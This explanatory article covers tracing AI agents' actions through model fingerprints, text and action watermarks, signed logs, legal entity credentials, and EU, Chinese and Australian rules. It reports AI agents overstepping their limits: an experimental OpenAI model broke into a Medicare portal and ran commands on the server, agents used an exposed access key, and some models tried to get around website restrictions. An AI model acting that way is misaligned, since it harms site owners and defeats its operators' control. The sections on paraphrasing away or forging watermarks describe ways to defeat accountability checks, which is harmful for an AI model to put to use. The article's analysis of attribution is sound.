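Shao and colleagues don't name the accused model, and they report no reply from its developer and no ruling. They say only that the model "may have been developed" from Qwen-2.5. By their account, the studies showed a resemblance that needed explaining but did not settle whether the model was copied.

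PDF gives the same score whichever model comes first, so the direction of copying has to come from dates, training records or versions saved early in training. The accused developer could publish such records to show that it trained its model independently. If the records instead confirmed that it had started from Qwen-2.5, no fingerprint could settle whether the licence allowed this or whether the developer had given proper credit.

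### What ancestry shows about an agent

If researchers find a hidden trigger in a popular model, a supplier's list of forbidden weight hashes will catch only exact copies. With a lineage fingerprint, the supplier could also find fine-tuned descendants. The supplier should treat a match as a reason for further tests, since the fine-tuning may have removed the trigger.

The supplier would struggle to apply the most reliable methods, however, because the furniture maker keeps the model's weights on its own server. The supplier could try secret prompts if the model's developer shared them, but a purchasing agent's harness might not pass unusual questions to the model or return its exact words. The agent may also use several models. Shao and colleagues warn that the other models' output can then dilute one model's fingerprint, and they leave this problem to future research.

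Even a certain match wouldn't identify the agent's principal. In July 2026 the South Korean company Upstage published Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model designed for agent work, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An Se-jun (2026) reports in *Upstage unveils Solar Open 2*, a Korean news article, that two GPUs are enough to run the model and that another company released a compressed version. If the supplier traced a fraudulent order to Solar Open 2, the sender could be anyone who had downloaded either version, and Upstage would have no list of the agents they run.

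Giving each recipient a different set of fingerprints narrows the search only when the owner distributes copies individually, because everyone who downloads a public model gets the same files. Even with individual copies, the fingerprints identify the company that received the copy, which may not be the one running it. An employee could have leaked the weights, or an intruder could have stolen them. If the company runs the model as a service, any of its customers could have sent the order.

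## Watermarks in text and in agent actions

An auditor needs a model's weights, or at least query access, to trace its ancestry. But the supplier may have only an email from the purchasing agent or a log of the agent's actions. A *watermark* is a statistical signal that someone deliberately puts into outputs or actions and later detects with a key. Unlike an implanted ownership fingerprint, it is present in the model's ordinary output.

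### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then picks one, partly at random. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermark that influences these picks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Protecting Agentic Systems' Intellectual Property via Watermarking*, describe it as an early design that later researchers improved on. It works like this:

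1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split changes from position to position, so no word is always green.
2. The software raises the probability of every green token a little, then picks a token as usual.
3. Later, a detector with the same key recreates each split and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

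An unmarked text should contain green tokens only as often as chance predicts. If γ is the share expected by chance, *T* is the number of tokens and *g* is the number of green ones, the detector calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.5) and the supplier receives a 200-token email with 130 green tokens. The number expected by chance is 100, give or take about 7, so z ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked emails of that length would score as high.

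A 20-token message with 13 green tokens has the same 65% share, but its z is only about 1.3. Roughly one unmarked message in eight would have at least 13 green tokens, so the supplier would learn very little. At that share, a detector needs about 180 tokens to reach a z of 4.

Even at a threshold of 4, a website that scanned ten million unmarked posts would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

The strength of a watermark depends on the text's content as well as its length. After "The capital of France is", only one word makes sense, so raising the probability of green tokens will rarely change which word the model picks. A chatty email can therefore carry a stronger watermark than a parts list of the same length.

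### SynthID

Favouring green tokens changes how often a model uses particular words, which can make its writing worse. Some newer designs keep those frequencies the same and change only how each word is randomly picked. For example, a model might give "sturdy" a probability of 60% and "strong" 40%. The software normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "sturdy" if the number is below 0.6. A watermarking program can instead calculate that number from the key and the preceding text. Over many texts, "sturdy" still appears 60% of the time, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the calculated numbers more closely than they would by chance.

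SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, belongs to this family. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tool-using agents, together with the paper's own watermark. SynthID-Text's detection rate was 96.6%, and the agents did about as well at their tasks as before. This is encouraging, but a few benchmark tasks can't establish how well the detector works on everything Gemini writes. Anyone relying on it would also need to know its false positive rate, since a detector that flagged every text would have a detection rate of 100%.

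### Why text marks suit agents poorly

The hinge order might be a *tool call* such as `order(item="hinge-40", quantity=4000)`. It has perhaps 20 tokens, and almost none of them can change. If the watermark changed 4000 to 5000, the supplier would ship a thousand extra hinges, and if it changed a bracket, the ordering system would reject the call. Wang, Li and colleagues object to token watermarks for this reason, as do Zhao and colleagues.

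The agent may also write text that nobody outside receives. Wang and colleagues, who designed the AgentProv test, point out that when a model calls a tool, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can discard the surrounding text and pass on only the structured call. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent on a social network that writes a sentence about bookmarking a post with a certain tag. The network records only the actions "bookmark" and "tag", so the watermarked sentence is lost. Platforms also often hide most of an agent's writing. Of 29 commercial agent platforms that Wang, Li and colleagues surveyed, 24 showed customers the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

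Text watermarks could still work on the purchasing agent's longer emails if the software running the model adds them. The furniture maker runs its own model, so it decides whether to add them.

### Marks in the choice of actions

An agent can often do the same thing in several ways. For example, it can move a file with one command, or copy the file and then delete the original. An action watermark uses a key to shift the model's natural preferences among such options.

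Wang, Li and colleagues propose AgentWM as a way to catch people who copy an agent. A competitor could send the agent thousands of requests, record its actions and train a cheaper model on the records. AgentWM gives each customer's records a different pattern of preferences, which the competitor's model also learns.

The researchers first used software to find 101 sets of equivalent actions in a large library of tools, across three fields: data, business and social tools. A customer's ID switches on between 5 and 20 of these sets. In each one, AgentWM favours a target option. If the option's normal probability is *p*, its new probability is

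*p* × e^δ / (*p* × e^δ + 1 − *p*),

where δ sets the strength of the mark. With *p* = 0.5 and δ = 2, the agent's records would contain the target option about 88% of the time instead of half the time.

To test this, the researchers trained 12 imitation models on marked records in each field, and another 12 on clean records. They gave each model new requests and counted how many known patterns appeared. Requiring at least three patterns separated the imitators from the clean models almost perfectly. A threshold of one or two sometimes flagged clean models that had matched a pattern by coincidence.

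They also tried to identify which customer had leaked the records. With 50,000 innocent customers in the pool, the best match was the right customer 92% of the time for data tools, 94% for business tools and 81% for social tools. An error means naming an innocent customer, so even 94% accuracy is only enough to start an investigation. Twelve clean models per field are also too few to show that false accusations of imitation would be rare.

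AgentWM can make an agent's log inaccurate because it edits the list of actions after the agent produces it and before the customer receives it. The list could name one email service when the agent used another. That may be harmless on a bill, but it would be a problem in a dispute about what the agent did.

### An identifier in the agent's plans

Huang and colleagues' AgentMark puts the watermark in the agent's decisions. At each step, the model lists its possible next moves with a probability for each, and the software uses the key to choose among them. As with SynthID-Text, each move is still chosen with its original probability. The sequence of choices encodes a binary identifier, which someone with the key can read from the log.

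The researchers compared AgentMark with a simpler method that favours a "green" half of the possible moves. They used simulated household jobs, such as heating an object and putting it away, and ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require online tools. The figures are the share of tasks the agents completed:

| Tasks | No watermark | Favouring green moves | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household jobs | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% |
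| Household jobs, separate test set | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% |

Favouring green moves reduced success most on the first set of household tasks, where the average number of steps also rose from about 20 to 26. A slightly worse move can do more harm than a slightly odd word in an essay, because it can leave the agent in the wrong room with more work to do. AgentMark made almost no difference to success on any of the three sets.

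The drawback is that each log holds little information. A ToolBench task carried about 4.9 bits on average, because one action was often far more probable than the others, which left little room to encode the identifier. A 24-bit identifier could distinguish about 17 million agents, and Huang and colleagues found that about 8 bits beyond the identifier's length kept the rate of false marks below 1%. The verifier would therefore need about 32 bits, or logs from about seven ToolBench tasks. The household tasks carried over 25 bits each, so two logs would usually be enough.

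### A disputed purchase

The supplier may have only one order to examine. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a similar case, in which the vendor of a shopping agent disputes a purchase made through it. Several companies have a copy of the log, and nothing in it proves who produced it.

At each step, AgentAnchor uses a key to split the agent's possible actions into two groups, then raises the probability of one group. The owner's identifier determines which one. The split also depends on a number that is new for each session, so watching one session doesn't reveal what the mark will look like in the next.

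To check a log, a verifier measures how well the actions fit the owner's key and how well they fit 1,999 random keys. It accepts the match only if at most one random key fits them as well or better. If the log contains too little evidence to single out one owner, the verifier gives no answer.

The researchers tested it on household jobs and on a simulated online shop. The verifier identified the right owner from a single log for 42 of 50 household jobs but only 13 of 30 shopping trips. It never attributed a log to the wrong owner or an unmarked log to anyone. When the researchers combined logs in groups of five, it identified the right owner for every group in both settings.

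The shopping result is closest to the supplier's problem, and it suggests that one order would often be too little to detect the mark. Many steps in the shop were searches, which can't carry the mark. The verifier also needs the agent's full log, including the probabilities of actions the agent didn't take. The supplier's own website records don't include these probabilities, so it would have to ask the furniture maker for the log and trust that they were genuine.

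Agents that learn on the job raise a further difficulty because their habits change as they build up memories and skills. In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a watermark designed for such agents and report that the verifier read 98.5% of the bits correctly, or 95.2% after an attack on the watermark. The verifier would read a long identifier correctly less often, since every bit must be right. If errors were independent, it would read all 24 bits of an identifier correctly about 70% of the time at the higher rate and 31% at the lower one. Extra bits for error correction would help, but the agent would have to take more actions to carry them.

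### Paraphrase, translation and training on marked output

Editing weakens a text mark because it replaces tokens that the key had influenced. If someone paraphrased the 200-token email and only half of the marked choices remained, the email would have about 115 green tokens, and z would fall from 4.2 to 2.1. With the same share of marked choices, the detector would need about 700 tokens to reach a score of 4 again. Translation replaces nearly every token, so it would mostly remove a mark of this simple kind. Partly for this reason, researchers have designed marks that depend on the meaning of a passage instead of its exact words.

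Rewording a log can make an action watermark harder to read if the verifier uses the log's text to recreate the key's choices. When Huang and colleagues reworded the descriptions of what the agent had seen at each step, without changing the situation described, the verifier recovered the right bits from an average of only 17% of the steps. The test was deliberately severe and meant for cases where the original log is missing.

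AgentAnchor instead sorts each description into one of four broad groups by meaning, so rewording usually doesn't change the result. In a slightly stricter test on 50 household jobs, the verifier named the right owner for 37 of the original logs. That number fell to 23 after moderate paraphrasing and to 35 after machine translation into Spanish and back. Moderate paraphrasing also led the verifier to name a wrong owner once. When the verifier checked logs in groups of five, it named the right owner every time after either change. Deleting steps did more harm. With 30% of the steps missing, the verifier could not name the owner from any single log, though it still succeeded for eight groups out of ten. All these results come from the methods' own designers.

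*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research showing that a model trained on another model's watermarked text can inherit the watermark, and AgentWM depends on the same effect for actions. Inherited marks can connect a model to the one whose answers it learned from, which comparing weights can't do. But inheritance also makes a mark harder to interpret. If the supplier found a provider's watermark in an email, the email might have come from the provider's model or from someone else's model that had learned from it.

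Fine-tuning a model needn't affect a watermark like SynthID-Text, because the software adds the watermark while picking tokens and doesn't store it in the weights.

People can also remove or forge both kinds of watermark, although Rahaman and colleagues found that new session numbers made forgeries much rarer in their tests.

### A key that its owner can replace

A watermark is partly a fingerprint, because a detector can look for it without the agent's help, and partly an issued credential, because someone chose the key, gave it to the software, and can replace it.

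Replacing a watermark key has a weaker effect than revoking a token. Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that someone has stolen its key, and switches to a new one the same day. Text written after that carries the new mark, but emails from February still carry the old one, and nobody can change the copies in other people's inboxes. The provider has to keep the old key to recognise those emails.

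After the theft, however, the old mark is poor evidence, because the thief can add it to new text and the mark contains no date. The supplier can refuse a revoked token at the next order, but it can't treat every text with the old mark as forged, since most of them are probably genuine. If the supplier's mail server had logged an email before the theft, the old mark in that email would still be some evidence.

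The watermarks described here use one secret key both to add the mark and to detect it, whereas anyone can check a signature with a public key. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with AgentAnchor's key could produce evidence against any owner, and they assume that key holders are honest. If the supplier held the key, the furniture maker could disown an order by claiming that the supplier had added the mark. A neutral verifier would have to hold the key for the mark to persuade a court.

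How a provider assigns keys also affects what a watermark can identify. A single key for all of Gemini's output can link a text only to Google's service, while a separate pattern for each customer, as in AgentWM, can point to an account.

### Signed metadata

The C2PA standard attaches a signed statement of origin, called a *manifest*, to a file. The signature covers the statement and a hash of the content, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. This check gives a yes or no instead of a score, and it works for documents of any length.

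A manifest can be lost because it is separate from the words or pixels. If the purchasing agent sends a signed PDF and someone at the supplier pastes its text into an email, the manifest is left behind, while a watermark in the wording would be copied too. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of where the content came from. Manifests and watermarks complement each other for documents, images and video, but plain text has nowhere to put a manifest. For the hinge order, a signature on the request itself would identify its source more directly.

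### Marking duties in the EU and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires some AI output to be recognisable to both people and machines. Companies that provide systems generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, so the grace period has just ended. Cobalt, another law firm, adds that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible.

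The law doesn't prescribe a technique, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out techniques for companies that choose to sign it. Under the Code, images, audio, video and document files generally need both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A watermark alone is enough for plain text, because plain text can't carry metadata.

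Very short text is exempt from watermarking, but plain text of more than 200 tokens needs a mark, even though detection may be less reliable than for very long text. The earlier arithmetic suggests that 200 tokens is a sensible threshold, at least for text whose wording can vary a lot. Providers may compensate for the lower reliability by limiting detector access to verified experts, so the supplier's staff might be unable to check an email themselves.

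The Code also requires signatories to keep existing metadata where they can when their systems transform someone else's content, as IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes. Following the Code is voluntary and doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

These duties would help the supplier less than they seem to. A compliant mark has to show that content is artificial, but the Code leaves further information about its origin optional, so two competing furniture makers using the same service could send emails with identical marks. A 20-token order would presumably count as very short text, if the duty covers tool calls at all. A separate rule in Article 50 may be more useful in practice. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that, since August, people must be told when they are dealing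 with an interactive AI system such as a chatbot.

China's labelling rules are about a year older. Otsuka and colleagues list the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content, which date from September 2025, and an accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025. They describe the labels as mandatory and warn that an agent that meets the EU's requirements may still break China's.

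## Who can be held responsible on each kind of evidence

Suppose the supplier ships 5,000 hinges on credit to a warehouse that nobody at the furniture maker recognises, and the maker refuses to pay. An employee may have misused the maker's purchasing agent, a web page may have hijacked it, or a thief may have used its token. A stranger's agent may also have used the maker's name. If the supplier kept only the text of the order, it can't tell which of these happened.

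To work out who is at fault, the supplier needs answers to several questions, and each kind of evidence covers only some of them:

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agent? | A signature from a key that an issuer registered to a known operator | A weight hash or model fingerprint, which all the model's users share |
| Who authorised it? | A signed mandate, or a token that names the principal | A workload certificate, an attestation or a model fingerprint |
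| Which model did it use? | An attestation or proof of inference from the time of the order, or a behavioural fingerprint with some chance of error | An API key, a token or an ordinary certificate |
| Did it act within its mandate? | The mandate together with a log of the agent's actions | Proof of identity alone |

The operator and the principal may be different companies. If the maker uses a commercial purchasing service, the service may sign the order with its own key. The supplier then has to ask the service which customer's session sent the order, and the service may refuse to answer without a court order.

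Which model was running matters if the fault lies with the model or its host. Suppose the maker's hosting company had secretly installed a cheaper model, which misread an order for 500 hinges as 5,000. The maker might have a claim against the host, but would need evidence from the time of the order. A behavioural test begun after the dispute arises covers only the model the service is running by then.

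To decide whether the agent stayed within its mandate, an investigator has to compare what the principal allowed with what the agent did. If the token allowed 5,000 hinges and the agent ordered 50,000, the supplier would also have to explain why its software accepted the order. A hijacked agent is harder to judge, since its order may be within the token's limits but contrary to the purchasing manager's instructions. The investigator would need those instructions and the pages the agent read.

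Even complete evidence establishes only the facts, and law or contract decides who pays. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template that countries can adopt, lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated order was. Without an agreement, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. The supplier's credit terms could therefore make the maker liable for every order signed with its key until it reports the key stolen, even if nobody can establish who sent the order.

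### Records that are still useful weeks later

Since a dispute may begin long after the agent has stopped running, the parties need a log that nobody could have quietly edited. One common design links the entries by their hashes, much as a TPM links the components it measures. The software calculates

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry n*)

for each new entry, and signs the result. Each entry should record the time, the instance, the action and the token that permitted it. If someone later changes the quantity in entry 3, *h*₃ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash.

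The maker could still delete the last few entries or, because it has the signing key, rewrite the whole log. To prevent this, its software can regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. The supplier could also return a signed receipt for each order, so that both companies hold a copy the other has signed. These measures show that the log hasn't changed since a certain time, but not that it was accurate to begin with, because the agent's own software usually writes it.

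The record should also lead to a *legal person*, a human or an organisation that can sign contracts and be sued. An agent has no legal personality or money of its own. The chain might run from a price-comparison helper to purchasing agent 7, then the purchasing manager, and finally the furniture maker's company. If the maker's server never recorded which employee started agent 7, the chain still reaches the company but can't identify the employee responsible.

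How far the supplier can rely on the final name in the chain depends on what the issuer checked. An ordinary website certificate may show only that the applicant controlled a web address. Anyone can register an address that resembles the furniture maker's, get a genuine certificate for it, and sign orders with valid signatures. The supplier needs an issuer that confirmed that the company exists and that the applicant was authorized to act for it.

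Finally, somebody has to keep the evidence. The hinge order's token expires after ten minutes, and the agent's certificate might be valid for only an hour. To check the signature a month later, the supplier needs the token, the public key, and proof of when the order arrived and that nobody had revoked the credential by then. If the supplier relies on the maker's website for the key, the key may no longer be there. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the automatic logs of high-risk systems, but an agent that buys hinges would probably not count as high-risk.

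Keeping logs for a long time also creates risks. Logs containing prompts, prices and names are valuable to thieves, and they can expose employees who had nothing to do with the dispute. The supplier could reduce these risks by keeping only hashes of the sensitive parts and leaving the full text with the maker, but the maker could then lose or withhold it.

### When a signature doesn't show who acted

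The supplier can conclude from a valid signature that the maker's agent placed the order only if it assumes that nobody else could use the key and that the maker controlled the agent's software. A shared key or a stolen token makes the first assumption false. If forty agents and six engineers all have the same API key, any of the forty-six could have placed the order, and so could anyone who stole the key.

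This weakness matters more in disputes than in everyday trade. Suppose, using invented figures, that the supplier receives 100,000 correctly signed orders in a year, 20 of them from thieves. Customers dispute 18 of those 20, along with 30 genuine orders that they regret or have forgotten. Signatures identify the wrong party in only 0.02% of all orders but in 37.5% of disputed orders (18 of 48). A supplier that trusts signatures in disputes because they are nearly always right overall could therefore often hold the wrong party responsible.

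Careless key management can also help a dishonest customer. A maker that regrets an order can claim that a thief placed it, and if dozens of people had the key, the supplier will struggle to disprove this. If each agent had its own key in secure hardware, the maker would have to argue that an intruder had controlled that particular machine, a claim investigators can check.

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on Australian government websites. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's account. In one case, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. A log that listed only the key would have pointed to whoever the agency had issued it to. In another, a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales automatically gave credentials to its visitors' browsers. A credential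 that every visitor receives can't distinguish one visitor from another.

### The Medicare portal incident

The most serious of the Australian cases involved a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had told an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained non-public access to the website. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

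Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports when the public found out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
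| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
| 23 September | The prime minister announces the incident | 96 |

Nothing in the public record shows that Services Australia traced the agent, or had even noticed it before the email. OpenAI identified the agent from its own records. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other victims.

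The attribution therefore came from the operator's log, and the agency had no credential or fingerprint it could check. The attribution was unusually simple because one company, OpenAI, had developed the model, run it and assigned the task. Even so, it depended on OpenAI having kept the records and deciding to search them. OpenAI then took another four weeks to disclose what it had found. It said it had wanted to investigate and give a full account, and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. After the email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

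OpenAI has accepted that it ran the agent. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and wrote that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Exactly what the agent did is less clear. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the website and found that the site's own code sent visitors to an entry point that needed no login. On this evidence, the agent might have only followed the site's code.

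OpenAI's account makes such an innocent explanation hard to accept. The company says the model ran commands on the server and wrote files there, and Services Australia's staff did find a vulnerability. But OpenAI's account of whether the model accessed credentials has changed. The September email reported no evidence that it had, while the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. When Martin wrote in late September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders couldn't check either version.

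Outside researchers have had some success attributing other incidents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to break into three public data providers, found in public records from a service that scans web addresses. The researchers used shared targets, tactics and timing to link two of the attempts, including one on an Australian health institute, to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. OpenAI responded that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

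This method resembles a behavioural fingerprint with very few known suspects. It could identify a company only because OpenAI had previously admitted to similar activity. Cable and colleagues work with the research group Transluce, whose *Incident Investigations* page lists a later case, from October, in which agents seemed to be searching historical newspapers. That entry reads "Model and operator unknown". Another entry from the same day names models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families that tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark tests. That information would help a website decide which models to watch for, but wouldn't allow it to bill anyone for the activity.

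Signed requests might have shortened the delay. If OpenAI's research agents had signed every request, OpenAI's name could have been in the portal's log on 19 June. But the portal would have had to record the signatures, and somebody would have had to notice the unusual requests. Agents that reach a website through another service can also leave that service's details in the log instead of their operator's. OpenAI says its agents used such services to get data from the Australian health institute.

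### Naming the organisation

Even a signed request can leave the supplier unsure which legal entity it is dealing with. The token for the hinge order names the issuer as "furniture-maker-auth", which isn't a company a court would recognise. The furniture maker may belong to a group of similarly named companies, only one of which agreed to pay for hinges.

A *legal entity identifier*, or LEI, is a 20-character code that identifies one organisation. A public database lists the registered name and address behind each code, and often the parent company. Financial regulators promoted the system after the 2008 crisis, during which banks struggled to work out which companies owed them money. Anyone can copy an LEI into an order, so the code alone doesn't prove who sent it.

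The *verifiable LEI*, or vLEI, turns the LEI into an issued credential. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the system, authorises issuers. An issuer checks the furniture maker's representatives and gives the company a signed credential containing its LEI. The company can then have credentials issued to people in particular roles, such as its purchasing manager. If the manager signs the agent's mandate with the key tied to that role, the supplier can check each signature from the order back to the foundation. The supplier also has to check that nobody has revoked any of the credentials, for instance because the manager has left.

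This would fill the largest gap in the hinge order's evidence. The supplier would know which company to invoice and who was entitled to make commitments on its behalf. The vLEI wouldn't show that the company was honest or able to pay, because a fraudster can register a real company. It also wouldn't show that the manager still controlled their key.

Another limitation is that only a few million organisations, a small fraction of the world's businesses, have LEIs. Individuals can get one only for business activities. A supplier could sensibly ask for a vLEI before shipping thousands of hinges on credit, but if it required one from everyone who wanted a price list, it would turn away most of its customers.

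### What governments ask for

Singapore has given some of the most specific advice. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and recording whom the agent is acting for. An addendum on securing agentic AI, which the country's Cyber Security Agency opened for consultation in October 2025, includes authenticating agents as one of several ways to limit what a compromised agent can reach. Both documents are guidance, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring them.

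Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, called in August for a common identity system covering people, devices and agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate. Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies, and his office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. He was talking about government systems, where one authority can require every agent to enrol, a power private suppliers don't have over their customers' agents.

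Australia's response to the Medicare incident puts the duty to report on the companies that build AI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and observed that developers can see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government will require AI companies to report hacks and will create a regulator, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026).

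A reporting duty suits a case like this one, where the operator could identify its agent but the victim couldn't. It would have been useless before 12 August, though, unless the law also required OpenAI to look for such incidents. It also can't help if nobody knows who the operator is.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Australia is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Under similar bribery laws, a company can be guilty because it failed to stop people who worked for it from paying bribes, even if no director intended a crime. This could help with agents, since prosecutors would find it hard to prove what an agent intended, but they would still have to prove whose agent it was.

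The EU's rule on chatbots and a 2019 California law on bots can require operators to disclose that a person is dealing with a machine, but not which machine. The central platform that China's internet regulator has called for would go further and name an agent's developer. None of these measures yet requires every private agent to present an ID that can be traced to a legal person.

### Objections to mandatory IDs

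Privacy is the most obvious objection. If a person's agent shows the same ID everywhere, a pharmacy, a newspaper and a political group can combine their records of what it did. They don't need the person's name to do this, and a single delivery address is enough to link all the records to that person. As people leave more errands to agents, these records would come to cover a large part of their lives.

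Designers can reduce this risk by giving the agent a different key for each service. They can also use *selective disclosure*, which lets someone reveal part of a credential and keep the rest hidden. It can work like this:

1. The issuer combines each fact about the furniture maker with a separate random number and hashes the result, for example H(*random number*, "country", "Belgium").
2. It signs the list of hashes and gives the maker the facts and random numbers.
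3. The maker shows the supplier the signed list, along with only the facts it wants to reveal and their random numbers.
4. The supplier recalculates those hashes, finds them in the list and checks the issuer's signature.

The random numbers stop the supplier from guessing the hidden facts. Without them, the supplier could hash the name of every country and see which one matched. The maker could use such a credential to prove it is a registered business while browsing prices, and reveal its name only when ordering.

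In this simple form, however, two websites could still compare records and recognize the same credential, because the signed list looks the same each time. To prevent this, the issuer can supply a batch of single-use credentials or use more advanced cryptography that makes each presentation look different.

Holding someone responsible is harder to reconcile with privacy. If the supplier knows only that some verified company sent the order, it has nobody to sue. The issuer could reveal the company's name under a court order, but it would then have to keep identifying records. Privacy advocates fear such records because a government could demand them in secret or a thief could steal them. Cryptography can hide the name from the supplier, but people still have to decide when someone else should be able to reveal it.

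Mandatory IDs could also exclude people with good reasons to avoid them. A journalist might not want a company to know that their agent is researching it, and someone hiding from a violent partner might not want their agent's activity to be traceable. A one-person workshop may find the paperwork too much. Chan and colleagues suggested issuing IDs automatically and giving agents without IDs slower access. These measures would help, but only if the slower service is good enough to use. If most websites turned away agents without IDs, people would need IDs for their agents in practice, even if the law didn't require them.

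The issuers' power may be the most difficult problem. An issuer that can cancel an agent's credential everywhere can stop a business from trading, whether by mistake, under political pressure or to help a commercial rival. Competition among many issuers limits that power, but it also lets fraudsters go to the least careful one. The web had this trouble in 2011, when an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificates, so its honest customers had to replace theirs in a hurry.

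These objections are much stronger against requiring ID for everything than against requiring it for large credit orders. The supplier already asks human customers for a company name before it ships goods on credit, and it doesn't need to ask who is looking at its hinges. A rule based on the action an agent requests would keep most everyday browsing anonymous and still give the supplier a name when money is at stake.

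### Agents that present no credential

A person who runs an open-weight model at home has no hosting company, so a law that requires hosting companies to issue IDs wouldn't apply. Lawmakers could instead require the person to register, but this would mostly affect people willing to obey.

Governments could also require websites to refuse agents without IDs. The websites would then need a behavioural test to distinguish unidentified agents from human visitors, and they would sometimes turn away a person by mistake.

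An agent without a credential isn't necessarily suspicious, since its owner may value privacy or may never have heard of credential schemes. A supplier can protect itself by asking for payment in advance. Older kinds of evidence may still lead to a fraudster. Someone has to collect stolen hinges from a real address, and an internet provider may know who was using a connection.

Such evidence is much scarcer when an agent only copies data or tries to break into a server. To Services Australia, OpenAI's agent was one of these, and the agency learned whose it was because OpenAI had kept records, searched them and emailed it. Someone running an open-weight model at home may keep no records and has far less reason to notify those affected.
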